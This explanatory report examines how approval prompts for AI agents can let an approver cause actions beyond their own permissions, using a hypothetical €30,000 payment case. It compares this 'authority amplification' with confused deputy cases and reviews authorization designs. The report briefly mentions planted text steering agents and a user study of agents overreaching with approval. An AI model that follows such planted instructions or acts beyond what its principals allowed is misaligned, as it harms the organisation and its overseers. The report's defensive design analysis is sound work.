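# Keeping AI Agents' Actions Within the Permissions of the People Who Approve Them

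## Who acts when a person approves an AI agent's action

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, so it can search a database, edit a file, send an email or pay an invoice. Many agent products ask a person for approval before certain steps, because agents make mistakes and outsiders can sometimes steer them by planting text in a web page or a message. Once the person approves, a program carries out the step using a credential, which is a key, password or similar piece of data that shows another computer system which account a request comes from. That account's permissions may not match those of the person who approved the step.

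Programs acted for people long before language models existed, but Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that with agents, the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may now all be different parties. They see this as a return of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own wider permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. An approval step adds another party, the person who approves the action.

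### From request to effect

In a hypothetical company, the finance department uses an agent to pay suppliers. An analyst tells the agent to pay the printing firm's latest invoice. The analyst is the requester, the person who gives the agent its task. The company is the deployer because it set up the agent, chose its tools and supplied its credentials.

The model reads the invoice and produces a tool call, a short structured text with the name of a tool (say, "release payment") and the values to use (the printing firm's account, €30,000). No money moves until the runtime, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, executes the call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction inside the agent, between a planner that forms intentions and an executor that carries them out. The main agent may also give part of the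 job, such as checking the invoice against the purchase order, to a second agent, called a sub-agent. Sub-agents can have separate memories and credentials, which is one reason Surapani and colleagues treat them as separate parties.

Before executing the call, the runtime can stop and ask the user for approval. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a personal agent, the runtime pauses at the boundary between agent and tool, records the tool's name, the proposed values and the reason for the call, and sends the user an approval request. *SemaClaw* distinguishes requests for consent to an action, such as a payment, from questions about missing information, such as an invoice number, although both pass through the same component.

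The deployer largely decides whether a product asks for approval at all. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for linking models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself. It also says that a human with the power to deny a call "should" always be in the loop. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a product can omit the approval prompt and still conform. A blog post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains how a tool can also ask the user for confirmation during a call, after the runtime has sent the request.

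In the invented company, the prompt goes to a manager, the approver, who reads it and clicks "approve". The runtime then presents the agent's credential to the payment system and passes on the payee and the amount. The payment system, which is the service in this example, checks the credential and moves the money. The requester and the approver are often different people in a finance department, whereas a programmer using a coding assistant on a laptop is usually both.

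The analyst asks for a payment, the model chooses its details, the manager approves it, the runtime sends it and the service executes it. In the simplest setup, the message that reaches the service contains the agent's account, the payee and the sum, but nothing about the manager.

### How often agents ask

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 widely used coding, computer-use and enterprise agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them (71%) had approval steps during operation. Sixteen had scope configuration, which limits in advance the files, tools or networks an agent can touch, and 14 had written policies. The paper in one place calls approval the most widely deployed of these mechanisms, but by its own count scope configuration is in one more system. The figures come from public documentation, engineering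 blogs, system cards and incident reports, so they may omit controls that companies have not disclosed.

The 15 systems ask people to approve different things. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks by default for approval of each shell command, an instruction to the computer's operating system. Devin, another coding agent, asks for approval of a whole plan and later of the finished code change. The systems also show the approver different amounts of information. Some prompts amount to "Allow this action?" with no context, others print the raw command, and a few show the exact changes to a file line by line. Wang and colleagues sort approval steps along six dimensions: what the person approves, how granular each approval is, what triggers the prompt, which answers are available, how the product limits fatigue and how much the person sees. These dimensions don't include the approver's own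 permissions, so the survey is good evidence that agents ask people for approval but doesn't show whether those people could have performed the action themselves.

A count of products also shows little about how many individual actions a person looks at. In Anthropic's research, as summarised by the software company Cosmic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. Finance and accounting made up 4.0% of the calls, and software engineering 49.7%. But a human can be in the loop without approving each action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, lists three usual arrangements: the agent waits for approval before a consequential action, it acts and a person inspects the result, or it runs freely and halts only when something looks risky. The 73% may therefore include calls that no one approved with a click like the manager's.

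Companies are also trying to ask for approval less often, because people who face dozens of prompts stop reading them. One method is to run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage, and let it act there without prompts. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, goes further and has an automated classifier allow or block some actions. It writes that only a small share of actions reach the classifier, since lists of pre-approved commands and sandboxing already cover many of the rest. In sandboxed designs, the remaining prompts tend to concern actions that affect something outside the sandbox, such as payments. For these actions, it matters a great deal which account's permissions apply.

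### What the service checks

When the request arrives, the payment system checks who is making it (authentication) and whether the rules allow that party to do this particular thing (authorization). A request can pass authentication and fail authorization, like an employee whose badge is genuine but does not open the vault.

The rules take several forms. An access-control list is attached to a resource, such as a file or a bank account, and records who may do what with it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* illustrates this with a table that has a row for every user and a column for every resource, where each column is an access-control list. In its example, Alice, Bob and Carol may all read the system's password file, but only Alice and Carol may write to a second file. Keeping such lists person by person is tedious, so organisations often define roles. A role is a named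 set of permissions, such as "payments manager", that a person gains with the job and loses on leaving it.

A service account is an account that belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. Companies have used service accounts for decades, mostly for programs that do the same few things every night. An AI agent, however, chooses its actions while it runs, so the deployer cannot list them all beforehand. Surapani and colleagues warn that deployers who respond by granting broad credentials in advance create standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active whether or not the current task requires them.

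The runtime usually sends a token with each request instead of a password. An authorization system issues this piece of data, and the service accepts it as proof that permission was granted. The token usually carries scopes, which are labels for the kinds of action it covers. A simple scope such as "email.send" lets the holder send email but does not limit the recipient or the purpose.

This vocabulary has no agreed term for the manager's click, which signals the runtime to continue. The click does not authenticate the agent, and unless the deployer has built something further, it does not give the payment system an authorization it can inspect. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to bind an agent's identity to a human's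 to support "human-in-the-loop" authorizations. They put the question out for public comment and do not propose an answer.

### Permission and authority

The access-control list shows what the manager may do directly, but not everything the manager can bring about. Security researchers have a name for this difference.

In a mailing-list discussion that began with Nicol's *Permity* (2026), Alan Karp used a personal home page to illustrate the difference between permission and authority. The page is a file that only the site's administrator and the web server program have permission to read. When a visitor types in the address, the server reads the file and sends back the contents. In Karp's terms, the visitor lacks permission to read the file but has the authority to see what is in it. Someone who checked only the permissions might conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets.

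The earlier paper *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permissions from authority. Permissions are the actions a program may perform on objects it can directly access, while authority covers the effects it may cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. Suppose Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice may talk to Bob and sends him copies. Bob then has authority to read the file, which depends both on Alice's permissions to read it and talk to him and on her actually sending him the text. If she stops, Bob loses that authority even though no permission has changed.

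Access rules alone therefore cannot determine a person's authority, which also depends on what the programs in between do. Karp notes that if a service changes its behaviour, the authority of everyone who can call it changes, even though their permissions stay the same. A deployer who connects an approval button to a payment agent makes this kind of change.

Not everyone uses "permission" and "authority" this way. Nicol, who started the discussion, found them nearly synonymous in ordinary English and took permission to mean what a policy allows and authority to mean what the machinery can do. Karp rejected that reading, and Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Paradigm Regained*, compared the confusion to the long period when scientists did not clearly distinguish heat from temperature. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) proposed formal definitions, using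 a small model programming language, because they thought Miller's informal ones needed a firmer basis. Miller and Shapiro's sense is the useful one for approvals, because a manager who clicks a button causes a payment without directly invoking anything in the payment system.

The authority an agent gets from its account is called ambient when the agent can use it merely by naming a target, without presenting anything that shows which grant it relies on. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a person walks up to a door and it opens if it "deems the person worthy". Files on most computers work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, and the operating system allows or refuses the request based on whose account the program runs under.

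Running programs with all of the user's authority is convenient, but it gives them more access than they need. A game of Solitaire needs a window to draw in and perhaps one file for saved games, but as Miller and Shapiro observe, it runs with all of the player's authority and could go through the player's email. Their other example is the Unix command that copies a file. The user types two file names, and the program receives only those names, as text. To open whichever files the user names, it needs access to everything the user can open, even though each job involves only two files.

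A payment agent with a single service account is in much the same position. If its runtime attaches the same token to every request, the token identifies the account but not a specific grant for this payment. Requests from the analyst's task, a director's task and a scheduled overnight run would look the same in the payment system, and each could use the account's full limit.

### A €30,000 payment

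The invented company has the following rules. The people and sums are an illustration and describe no real case.

| Party | Part in the payment | What the access rules permit |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Requester | Draft payments, but not release them |
| Manager | Approver | Release payments of up to €10,000 |
| Agent's service account | Account under which the runtime acts | Release payments of up to €50,000 |

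The agent proposes to pay the printing firm €30,000, and the manager clicks "approve". The runtime sends the request under the service account. The payment system authenticates the account, finds a limit of €50,000 and releases the money. No check has failed and nobody has broken in. But if the manager had logged in to the payment system and entered the same payment by hand, the system would have refused it, because the manager's own limit is €10,000. It would have refused a payment of any amount from the analyst. The manager can now authorize payments of up to €50,000, as long as the agent proposes them.

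Perhaps the company trusts the agent's invoice checks and meant to let managers approve larger payments that the agent had prepared, in which case it raised the managers' limit without writing that down. Or it may have set the account's limit at €50,000 because directors approve payments too, and nobody considered what would happen when a manager was asked to approve €30,000. The table would look the same in both cases, because it lists two limits for the payment without showing which one should have applied.

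## Authority amplification and how it differs from similar failures

Authority amplification occurs when an approved agent action has an effect that the approver had no permission to cause without the agent. The €30,000 payment is an example because the payment system applied the service account's €50,000 limit instead of the manager's €10,000 limit.

Authority amplification can occur without harm or deceit. The company may owe the printing firm exactly €30,000, and everyone involved may be honest. The payment is still amplification even if the company deliberately let managers approve larger payments once the agent had checked the invoice.

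Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest a way to tell deliberate from accidental amplification. They imagine a workflow that accepts only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether a draft may leave the organisation. The answer carries little information but can release confidential data. They argue that the power to give it must come from a grant to the approver or from an authorised decision procedure. A company makes such a grant when it writes down that "managers may approve agent-prepared payments up to €50,000", but not when it only connects a button to the agent.

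Accidental amplification is easy to overlook because it widens the manager's authority without changing anyone's permissions. An auditor would see €10,000 beside the manager's name in the payment system's access list both before and after the company installed the agent. *Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments* describes this gap in conventional safety analyses of access control, which detect the permissions a person can acquire but not the effects they can cause indirectly.

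### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The best-known case of this kind happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy recounts it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story."

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. It was stored in a directory called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let it write to that file, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own directory.

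The same directory contained the billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. When the compiler tried to open (SYSX)BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a home files license. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

The user who ran the compiler had no permission to write to the billing file. The compiler did, through a license it had been given only to save its statistics. It also had the user's permissions, and it should have used those for the debugging output and the license for the statistics. But a request to open a file did not specify which permission it relied on, so the operating system allowed the request if either permission was sufficient. Hardy called a program in this position a confused deputy.

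Hardy then considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to other directories, but users had good reasons to put it there. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the name "SYSX" didn't exist when the programmers wrote this part of the compiler. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL in particular, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He concluded that the code was correct when written and became wrong when his team added the license.

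Tymshare added a way for a program to "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also needed authority over things other than files. Hardy concluded that the system needed capabilities, which are references that carry their own permission. A user could then pass the compiler only a file the user was already allowed to write.

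The payment agent can fail in the same way. As long as its account's limit is no higher than its least senior approver's, no approver can use it to release more than their own limit. But if someone raises the account's limit to €50,000 so that directors can use the agent too, a manager's click can release €30,000. That is more than the manager is allowed to release, even though no one has changed the agent's code.

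Surapani and colleagues list three differences between Hardy's operating-system case and an AI agent. The agent's choice of action depends on its prompt and is partly random. The authority involved is spread over people, deployers, sub-agents and services. A hostile request may arrive inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas Hardy's user typed a file name into a command. These differences make the confusion harder to trace, but none of them was necessary for the failure in the manager's case, because a fully predictable payment program with the same account and button would also have released the €30,000.

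### A formal condition for agents

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the confused deputy as a condition on the access rules. They write the rules as a set R of pairs. If the pair (Alice, Alice's calendar) is in R, Alice may use that calendar. When an agent's action reaches some target resource, a confused deputy occurs if

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

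In words, the user lacks the permission, the agent has it, and the action proceeds.

In their example, a logged-in user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The pair (user, HR database) is missing from R, because this user may not open the HR database. The pair (agent, HR database) is in R, because the agent does administrative work there. Both halves of the condition hold, so if the agent runs the query, it gives the user data they could not have obtained directly. If the user worked in HR and had access, the first half would be false, and running the same query would not make the agent a confused deputy.

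The user's login does not change the outcome. Siu and colleagues classify the case as a failure of source authorization, their requirement that an agent carry out instructions only from authorized sources. But their formula for this requirement holds whenever instructions come from an authenticated user, as they do here. A check built on that formula alone would let the salary query through, so someone also has to compare the action with the user's permissions.

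"User" here means the person who started the task, and Siu and colleagues limit their framework to one agent acting for one authenticated user. The condition does not mention a separate approver. Suppose the head of HR, who has access to the database, approves the salary request. Under the condition, this is still a confused deputy, because the person who started the task lacks access. It is not authority amplification, because the head of HR could have run the query personally. If a team leader without access approves the request instead, it is both a confused deputy and authority amplification.

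The pairs in R are also too coarse for the payment. The manager may use the payment system, so (manager, payment system) belongs in R, and the condition would not flag the €30,000. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), which models how authority passes between programs, pairs each object with a right, so releasing €10,000 and releasing €30,000 can count as different privileges. Its definition of the confused deputy has four parts: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege because of that request. Hardy's compiler meets all four, and so does the payment agent if the manager's click counts as the request. The causal requirement is useful for approvals, since a click does not cause a payment that a scheduled run would have released anyway.

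Some writers define "confused deputy" differently. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), it is an agent with legitimate authority that an attacker manipulates, through planted text, into serving the attacker's goal. This definition does not depend on the person's own permissions. If planted text leads an agent to propose a €5,000 payment to a stranger and the manager approves it, the agent may well be a confused deputy in this sense, but no authority has been amplified, because the manager could have paid the €5,000 by hand. Conversely, a product that defends well against planted text can still let a manager approve a €30,000 payment that the manager could not make by hand.

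### Similar cases that are not amplification

Token theft may cause the same loss, but *Delegation Without Trust* treats it as a separate threat, in which an attacker takes a token from an agent or tool and uses it elsewhere. If a thief used the payment agent's token to release €30,000, the payment system would misidentify the caller, and nobody would have approved the payment. In the manager's case, the system identified the caller correctly. Cancelling the token would stop the thief, but once the company issued a new one, the manager could go on approving payments of €50,000.

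People also approve harmful actions that are within their own permissions. A manager who approves an €8,000 payment for a convincing fake invoice could have made the same mistake without an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) suggests that such approvals are common. In one condition of this user study, which simulated a day, participants wrote standing rules for when an agent should act, ask or refrain. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions under those rules, of which participants had approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. These figures cover only actions that ran, so they don't show how often people approve when asked. For private data, where every action was overreach, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", although "never" would have blocked all of that overreach without stopping any action the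 task required. A person who lets an agent share private data that was theirs to share gains no authority by it, so checking the approver's permissions would not have stopped the action. Better prompts or firmer rules might have.

An agent can also have more permissions than its task needs. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of security risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a tool that only needs to read a database but connects with an account that can also change and delete records. It also describes a tool meant to read one user's documents that connects with an account that can open everyone's. The second tool can show a user other people's files, which is authority amplification if that user approved the action.

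Excess permissions and amplification often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose the payment agent has a €50,000 limit but handles only invoices under €5,000, and only directors, who can release €50,000 themselves, approve its payments. The agent's limit is far higher than it needs, but the directors' approvals don't amplify anything. Now suppose the company gives the agent an account that can make only one payment, €30,000 to the printing firm, and the manager, who can't release that much alone, approves it. The agent has exactly the permissions the task needs, but the approval is still amplification. Reducing an agent's permissions leaves less room for amplification, but it doesn't ensure that the approver is allowed to take the action.

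Finally, a person can lend authority openly. Windows supports this through User Account Control, the feature that stops programs from making administrative changes without consent. According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, when a standard user tries to run a program that needs administrator access, Windows prompts for an administrator's name and password. If an administrator types them in, the program runs. The standard user has now done something their own account does not allow, but the administrator could have done it alone, so there is no amplification.

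Windows also shows different prompts to different people. An administrator working in the usual mode gets a prompt that needs only a "yes", because that account already has the access in question. A standard user gets the prompt for credentials and can't approve with a "yes" alone. The manager's button needs only a "yes" from any approver, even one whose account lacks the access in question.

Approval can therefore properly extend what a requester can achieve, up to the limit of the approver's own authority. The analyst cannot release any payment, but if a director with a €50,000 limit approves the analyst's request for €30,000, the payment goes through and the company's rules have worked as intended. A rule that checked every approved action against the requester's permissions alone would forbid this and leave approvals with little purpose.

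### Whose credentials run the action

Whether amplification can happen depends largely on whose account the service checks. When an agent runs on its own service account, the service applies that account's limits no matter who approved the action, so amplification is possible unless the company separately checks that the approver could have taken the action alone.

Giving an agent one employee's login has the same effect. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code product for building agents, the person who builds an agent (the "maker") can connect its tools with their own login. Microsoft (2026) lists this among ten misconfigurations it has seen in practice and warns that "every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions". New tools use the end user's credentials by default, and the product warns makers who change this. But makers can still use their own credentials unless an administrator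 disables that option.

When an agent uses the end user's credentials, each user signs in and the agent can do only what that user may do. But agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail, because nobody is there to sign in. A company that wants invoices paid overnight therefore has a practical reason to give the agent its own account.

The end user in Copilot Studio is the requester, who may or may not also be the approver. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends its built-in confirmation prompts when the end user also approves, and a different mechanism for workflows with separate reviewers. Using the requester's credentials prevents amplification if one person does both, but may not if the requester and approver are different people. Suppose a director asks the agent to settle the printing firm's account, the agent proposes €30,000, and the manager approves it.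 The payment goes through under the director's credentials, although it exceeds what the manager may release. This is still amplification, but it is milder than the original case because the director asked for the payment and could have made it.

Running the action under the approver's credentials closes this gap, because the service then applies the approver's own limit. But it also introduces the Trojan horse, which Hardy called the companion problem. A program runs with the authority of the person who started it, and may use that authority for something else. An agent with the manager's token could not pay €30,000, but an outsider who steered it might get it to pay €9,000 to the wrong firm.

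The table applies these choices to the analyst's request for €30,000, with the manager as approver.

| Credentials used | Limit the payment system applies | Result | Is amplification possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | €50,000 | Payment goes through | Yes, whenever the account may do more than the approver and nothing else checks the approver |
| Requester's (analyst) | No releases | Payment refused | Yes, if the requester may do more than the approver; no, if they are the same person |
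| Approver's (manager) | €10,000 | Payment refused | No, though the requester can gain up to the approver's level |

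## The rule that an approved action must be one the approver could take alone

The company can stop the €30,000 payment while keeping the agent on its own account instead of the manager's login. Before any money moves, the company can check whether the payment system would let this manager release €30,000 by hand. If not, the manager's approval has no effect. This check enforces the approver limit, the rule that an approved action may run only if the approver could have performed it without the agent.

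Most published designs follow the intersection rule, under which an agent acting for someone may do only what both that person and the agent have permission to do. This is similar to requiring that the approver could take the action alone, but the person whose permissions count is normally the user who gave the agent its task. In a company with separate reviewers, that user may never see an approval prompt.

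### Both rules applied to the payment

Let P(x) be the set of actions that the access rules let x perform directly, and let a be the proposed action, including details such as the amount. Then a may run

- under the approver limit, only if a ∈ P(approver);
- under the intersection rule, only if a ∈ P(user) ∩ P(agent).

The approver limit leaves out the agent's permissions, but if the agent uses its own account, the service checks them anyway. An approved action must then be in P(approver) ∩ P(agent), the overlap of the two sets of permissions, so the two rules allow the same actions when the user is also the approver.

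In the invented company, the analyst is the user and the manager is the approver. The table shows what happens to payments of €8,000 and €30,000 if the agent's account has its €50,000 limit.

| Whose permissions count | Releases allowed | €8,000 | €30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | Up to €50,000 | Runs | Runs |
| Manager and agent (approver limit) | Up to €10,000 | Runs | Refused |
| Analyst and agent (intersection rule) | None | Refused | Refused |
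| Analyst, manager and agent | None | Refused | Refused |

The analyst may draft payments but not release them, so P(analyst) contains no releases, and neither does its overlap with any other set. If the check also required the action to be in P(analyst), it would block every payment, including the €8,000 one that the manager could have released by hand.

The rules can also give the opposite results. If a director asks for the €30,000 payment and the manager approves it, the intersection rule allows it because the director and the agent may each release €50,000. The approver limit blocks it because the manager couldn't release that amount alone. A company that has built one of these checks can't assume it has the other.

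### Designs that check the user

In Microsoft's identity platform, an app that acts for a signed-in user needs delegated permissions. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of Alice, who uses an app to open a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. OneDrive checks whether Alice may read the file and whether she or an administrator has granted the app the Files.Read scope on her behalf. It refuses the request if either check fails, so even an app with the scope can't open a file in another user's drive that Alice may not read.

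The overlap, which Microsoft calls the effective permission, matters most when an app has broad permissions. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* gives the example of an administrator granting an app User.ReadWrite.All, which covers every user profile in the organisation. Someone using the app still can't edit a colleague's profile unless they could already do so without it.

Software that runs with no user signed in needs application permissions instead, which don't depend on what any user can access. In Microsoft's example, the delegated permission Files.Read.All lets an app read only the files the signed-in user can open, while the application permission of the same name lets it read every file in the organisation. The same distinction applies to AI agents. Microsoft describes an agent that schedules meetings for Alice under delegated permissions and can manage only her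 calendar. With delegated permissions, Microsoft's platform checks the permissions of the app and the signed-in user. If Alice's manager had to approve each meeting, the platform would not check the manager's permissions.

A demonstration that Red Hat, an enterprise software company, published in May 2026 puts numbers on the rule. It has three users, four agents and five documents, and it sorts access by department. Bob has access to Finance and Admin. The agent he uses, summarizer-tech, has access to Finance and Engineering. The overlap is

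{Finance, Admin} ∩ {Finance, Engineering} = {Finance}.

| Document | Open to | Bob alone | Bob through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering Roadmap | Engineering | No | No |
| Q4 Financial Report | Finance | Yes | Yes |
| Admin Policies | Admin | Yes | No |
| HR Guidelines | HR | No | No |
| All-Hands Summary | Everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Bob can read the Admin Policies himself but not through the agent, because the agent has no Admin access. He also can't use the agent to read the Engineering Roadmap, because he has no Engineering access, though the agent could open it for an engineer. An agent with broader access wouldn't extend Bob's own permissions. For example, another agent in the demonstration, reviewer-general, covers every department, but Bob still can't use it to read the HR Guidelines.

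When one agent calls another, Red Hat intersects the permissions of the user and every agent in the chain. Its tokens record the chain in order. Each added agent can sharply reduce access. Suppose summarizer-tech passed Bob's request to another agent, reviewer-ops, which covers Engineering and Admin. Any two of the three parties share a department, but no department is common to all three, so Bob could read only the All-Hands Summary. Red Hat checks the user and the agents, and its demonstration has no separate approver.

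GitLab, a software development platform, follows the same pattern. Its *Composite identity* describes a token that combines the agent's service account with the person who started the run, and GitLab applies the more restrictive of their roles. A Maintainer who uses an agent with the lower Developer role gets Developer access. The agent can't open a project for a user who lacks access to it, and it can't read a confidential issue that the user may read but its own account may not (GitLab, 2025). In OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization*, a guide to an open-source authorization system, the agent is a separate principal, and an explicit, revocable record shows that it may act for a given user. Siu and colleagues' condition for the confused deputy also concerns the user who started the task. None of these designs includes a check on a separate approver.

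### Stack inspection in Java

The intersection rule is older than AI agents. In the late 1990s, web browsers ran applets, small Java programs by unknown authors, alongside trusted Java libraries that could open the user's files. An applet couldn't open a file itself, but it could call a library function that could, so the library was a potential confused deputy. Netscape, Microsoft and Sun adopted a defence called stack inspection, which Wallach and Felten analysed in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (1998).

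While a program runs, the computer keeps a stack, a list of the functions in progress with the newest on top. Java labelled each entry with the owner of its code. Before a dangerous operation, such as opening a file, it checked the list from newest to oldest. If it reached code whose owner lacked the privilege for that operation, or code that had switched the privilege off, it refused the operation. If it first reached code that held the privilege and had explicitly switched it on, it allowed the operation. If it found none of these by the end of the list, Netscape's version refused the operation and the other two allowed it.

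Fournet and Gordon (2002), in *Stack Inspection*, describe the basic check as allowing only the rights shared by all the code on the call stack. In their example, a trusted function displays text on the screen and writes to a log file. When an applet calls it, the log entry fails because the applet has no right to write files. The function can override the check by taking responsibility for the write, so that the applet's lack of permission no longer matters. But code can switch on a privilege only if its owner holds it, so an applet cannot use the override to reach files.

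The override works much like human approval, though Fournet and Gordon were not writing about that. A function that holds a right can let a caller without it perform an action, just as a manager who may release €8,000 can let the analyst's payment go through. The function can do this only within its own rights, and the approver limit would restrict the manager in the same way. Java limited actions to the permissions that everyone involved shared, but also let a more trusted party vouch for a less trusted one.

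The check covered only code that was still on the stack. In another of Fournet and Gordon's examples, a trusted function asks an applet for a file name and then displays that file. The applet returns "secrets" and finishes, so its entry disappears from the stack. The check then finds only trusted code, and the function displays the file. A payment agent that copies a bank account number from an email has a similar weakness, because the sender has influenced the payment but neither rule checks the sender's permissions.

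Java no longer offers this protection. Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486* proposed permanently disabling the Security Manager, the part of Java that enforced it, and Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* confirms the change. *JEP 486* proposed this because developers had not relied on the Security Manager as the main protection for client-side code for many years, had rarely used it on servers, and because it was a burden to maintain. None of these reasons implies that the rule was wrong, but they suggest that a sound rule can fail commercially if it is a burden to use or maintain.

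### Designs that check the approver

Few published designs check whether a separate approver's own permissions cover the action. The clearest example is *ADR-133* (2026), a design record from the documentation of TYPO3, an open-source system for managing websites. Its title nearly states the approver limit: "An approver may only release a write they could run."

The developers had noticed that two earlier decisions left a gap, which the record describes as a confused deputy problem. An agent's run, once approved, continued under the identity of the person who started it, but anyone with a general right to approve could release other people's paused runs, whatever tools those runs were about to use. A non-administrator could therefore approve the use of an administrator-only tool, which would run with the privileges of whoever had started the task.

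Under the new rule, TYPO3 looks up the approver's current account and runs the tool's own permission check on each pending write. If any write in the batch fails, it refuses the whole approval and returns the run to the queue, where someone with the right permission can still approve it. It also refuses approvers whose accounts no longer exist. Read-only calls are exempt, so an approver can release a read that they couldn't perform themselves. The developers accepted this because the run's owner still needs permission for the read, and the approver can't see the owner's results.

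The person who started the run also needs permission for the writes, so TYPO3 in effect allows only what both the requester and the approver have permission to do. That works when approval is a second check on something the requester could have done alone, but in the invented company it would block the analyst's €8,000 payment. When the developers adopted the rule, it had no practical effect on TYPO3's built-in tools, because none of those tools declared a write. The developers built it for later tools and tools from outside.

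A tutorial by Auth0 (2025), a company that sells login and authorization services, is a better match for the case of the analyst and the manager. It describes an agent for a zoo where any employee can report an emergency, but only the emergency coordinator has permission to start the emergency protocol. The coordinator gets a notification on their phone. If they approve, the agent receives a token issued for the coordinator, and the zoo's software accepts the request because that token carries the permission. The employee who reported the emergency doesn't need that permission. Using the coordinator's token enforces the approver limit, so nobody has to write a separate check that compares the action with the approver's permissions.

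Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a payment system from their company, ChainIT, that includes an explicit version of the rule. An agent may pay within limits a person has granted it. A payment outside those limits, such as one to a new payee, needs approval from a person who has authority for it independently of the agent. The paper is a vendor's account of its own architecture and gives no test results.

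Other designs choose and record approvers carefully but don't compare their permissions with the action. In *xChk* (2026), policy rules select approvers by the action's type and severity, so whoever writes the policy must pick people who are permitted to take the action themselves. In AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, reviewers use an approval application that holds the credentials to resume the paused workflow. AWS recommends logging who approved what and when, but none of its seven implementation steps compares the reviewer's permissions with the action. The sample code in *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, checks that the policy allows the agent's request and that an authenticated person approved that exact request, but not whether that person could have carried it out.

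### The argument for the approver limit

The argument for the rule assumes that an access policy determines who may cause which effects, and that people who approve an action exercise their own authority. If the action exceeds that authority, nobody entitled to approve it has done so, and the system should not run it.

It seems right to apply the manager's €10,000 limit to approvals, because the limit would be nearly pointless if it covered typing in a payment but not clicking a button that makes the same payment. But the payment system also lists a €50,000 limit for the agent's account, and someone who reads the policy literally could say that it permits the agent to make a payment above the manager's limit.

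The assumption about approvers is more contentious. Surapani and colleagues would ask of any agent deployment whether a non-expert can understand from the prompt "what authority they are lending." That wording fits the argument, since people can lend only what they have. Zhou and Zhang define approval more broadly, as a confirmation by the user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do. Under this definition, a reviewer's power might come from the designation. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide rules on agents, uses approval to separate the agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to allow it.

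The manager's €10,000 limit applies even if the manager's approval is treated as the company's act. A company can only decide things through people, and it sets limits like this one on who may commit it and for what sums.

The remaining claim is that nobody entitled to decide has done so. In the case of the €30,000 payment, the analyst has no authority to release payments, and the amount is above the manager's limit. The agent can't authorize the payment either, if Blackburn and colleagues are right that an agent is "a subject of authority, not a source of it." That leaves the company, and whether it has authorized the payment depends on what it intended when it set up the agent's account.

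### Whether the approver had authority in law

A court may face the same question after the money has gone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) discusses approvals sent through the messaging service Slack, where a team member can approve an agent's request for additional permissions. The approval changes what the agent can access, but the general law must settle after the act whether the approver had authority to give it, whether the act binds the company and whether the other party may rely on it. Blycha and colleagues think this may be adequate for low-risk acts inside one organisation with trusted approvers, and probably inadequate for high-risk acts or those involving several parties. They have an interest in stressing this gap because they propose their own legal and technical architecture to close it, but the gap exists whether or not their remedy is a good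 one.

In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts for another, as the manager acts for the company. The manager has actual authority to do what the company has indicated they should do. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a test from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US law, under which an agent has authority for an act only if they reasonably believed their authority covered it. The paper is about AI agents, but the test also suits the manager. A manager who knows about the €10,000 limit would struggle to claim authority for €30,000 merely because the approval button worked. They would have a better case if the finance director had told them to approve whatever the AI agent prepared.

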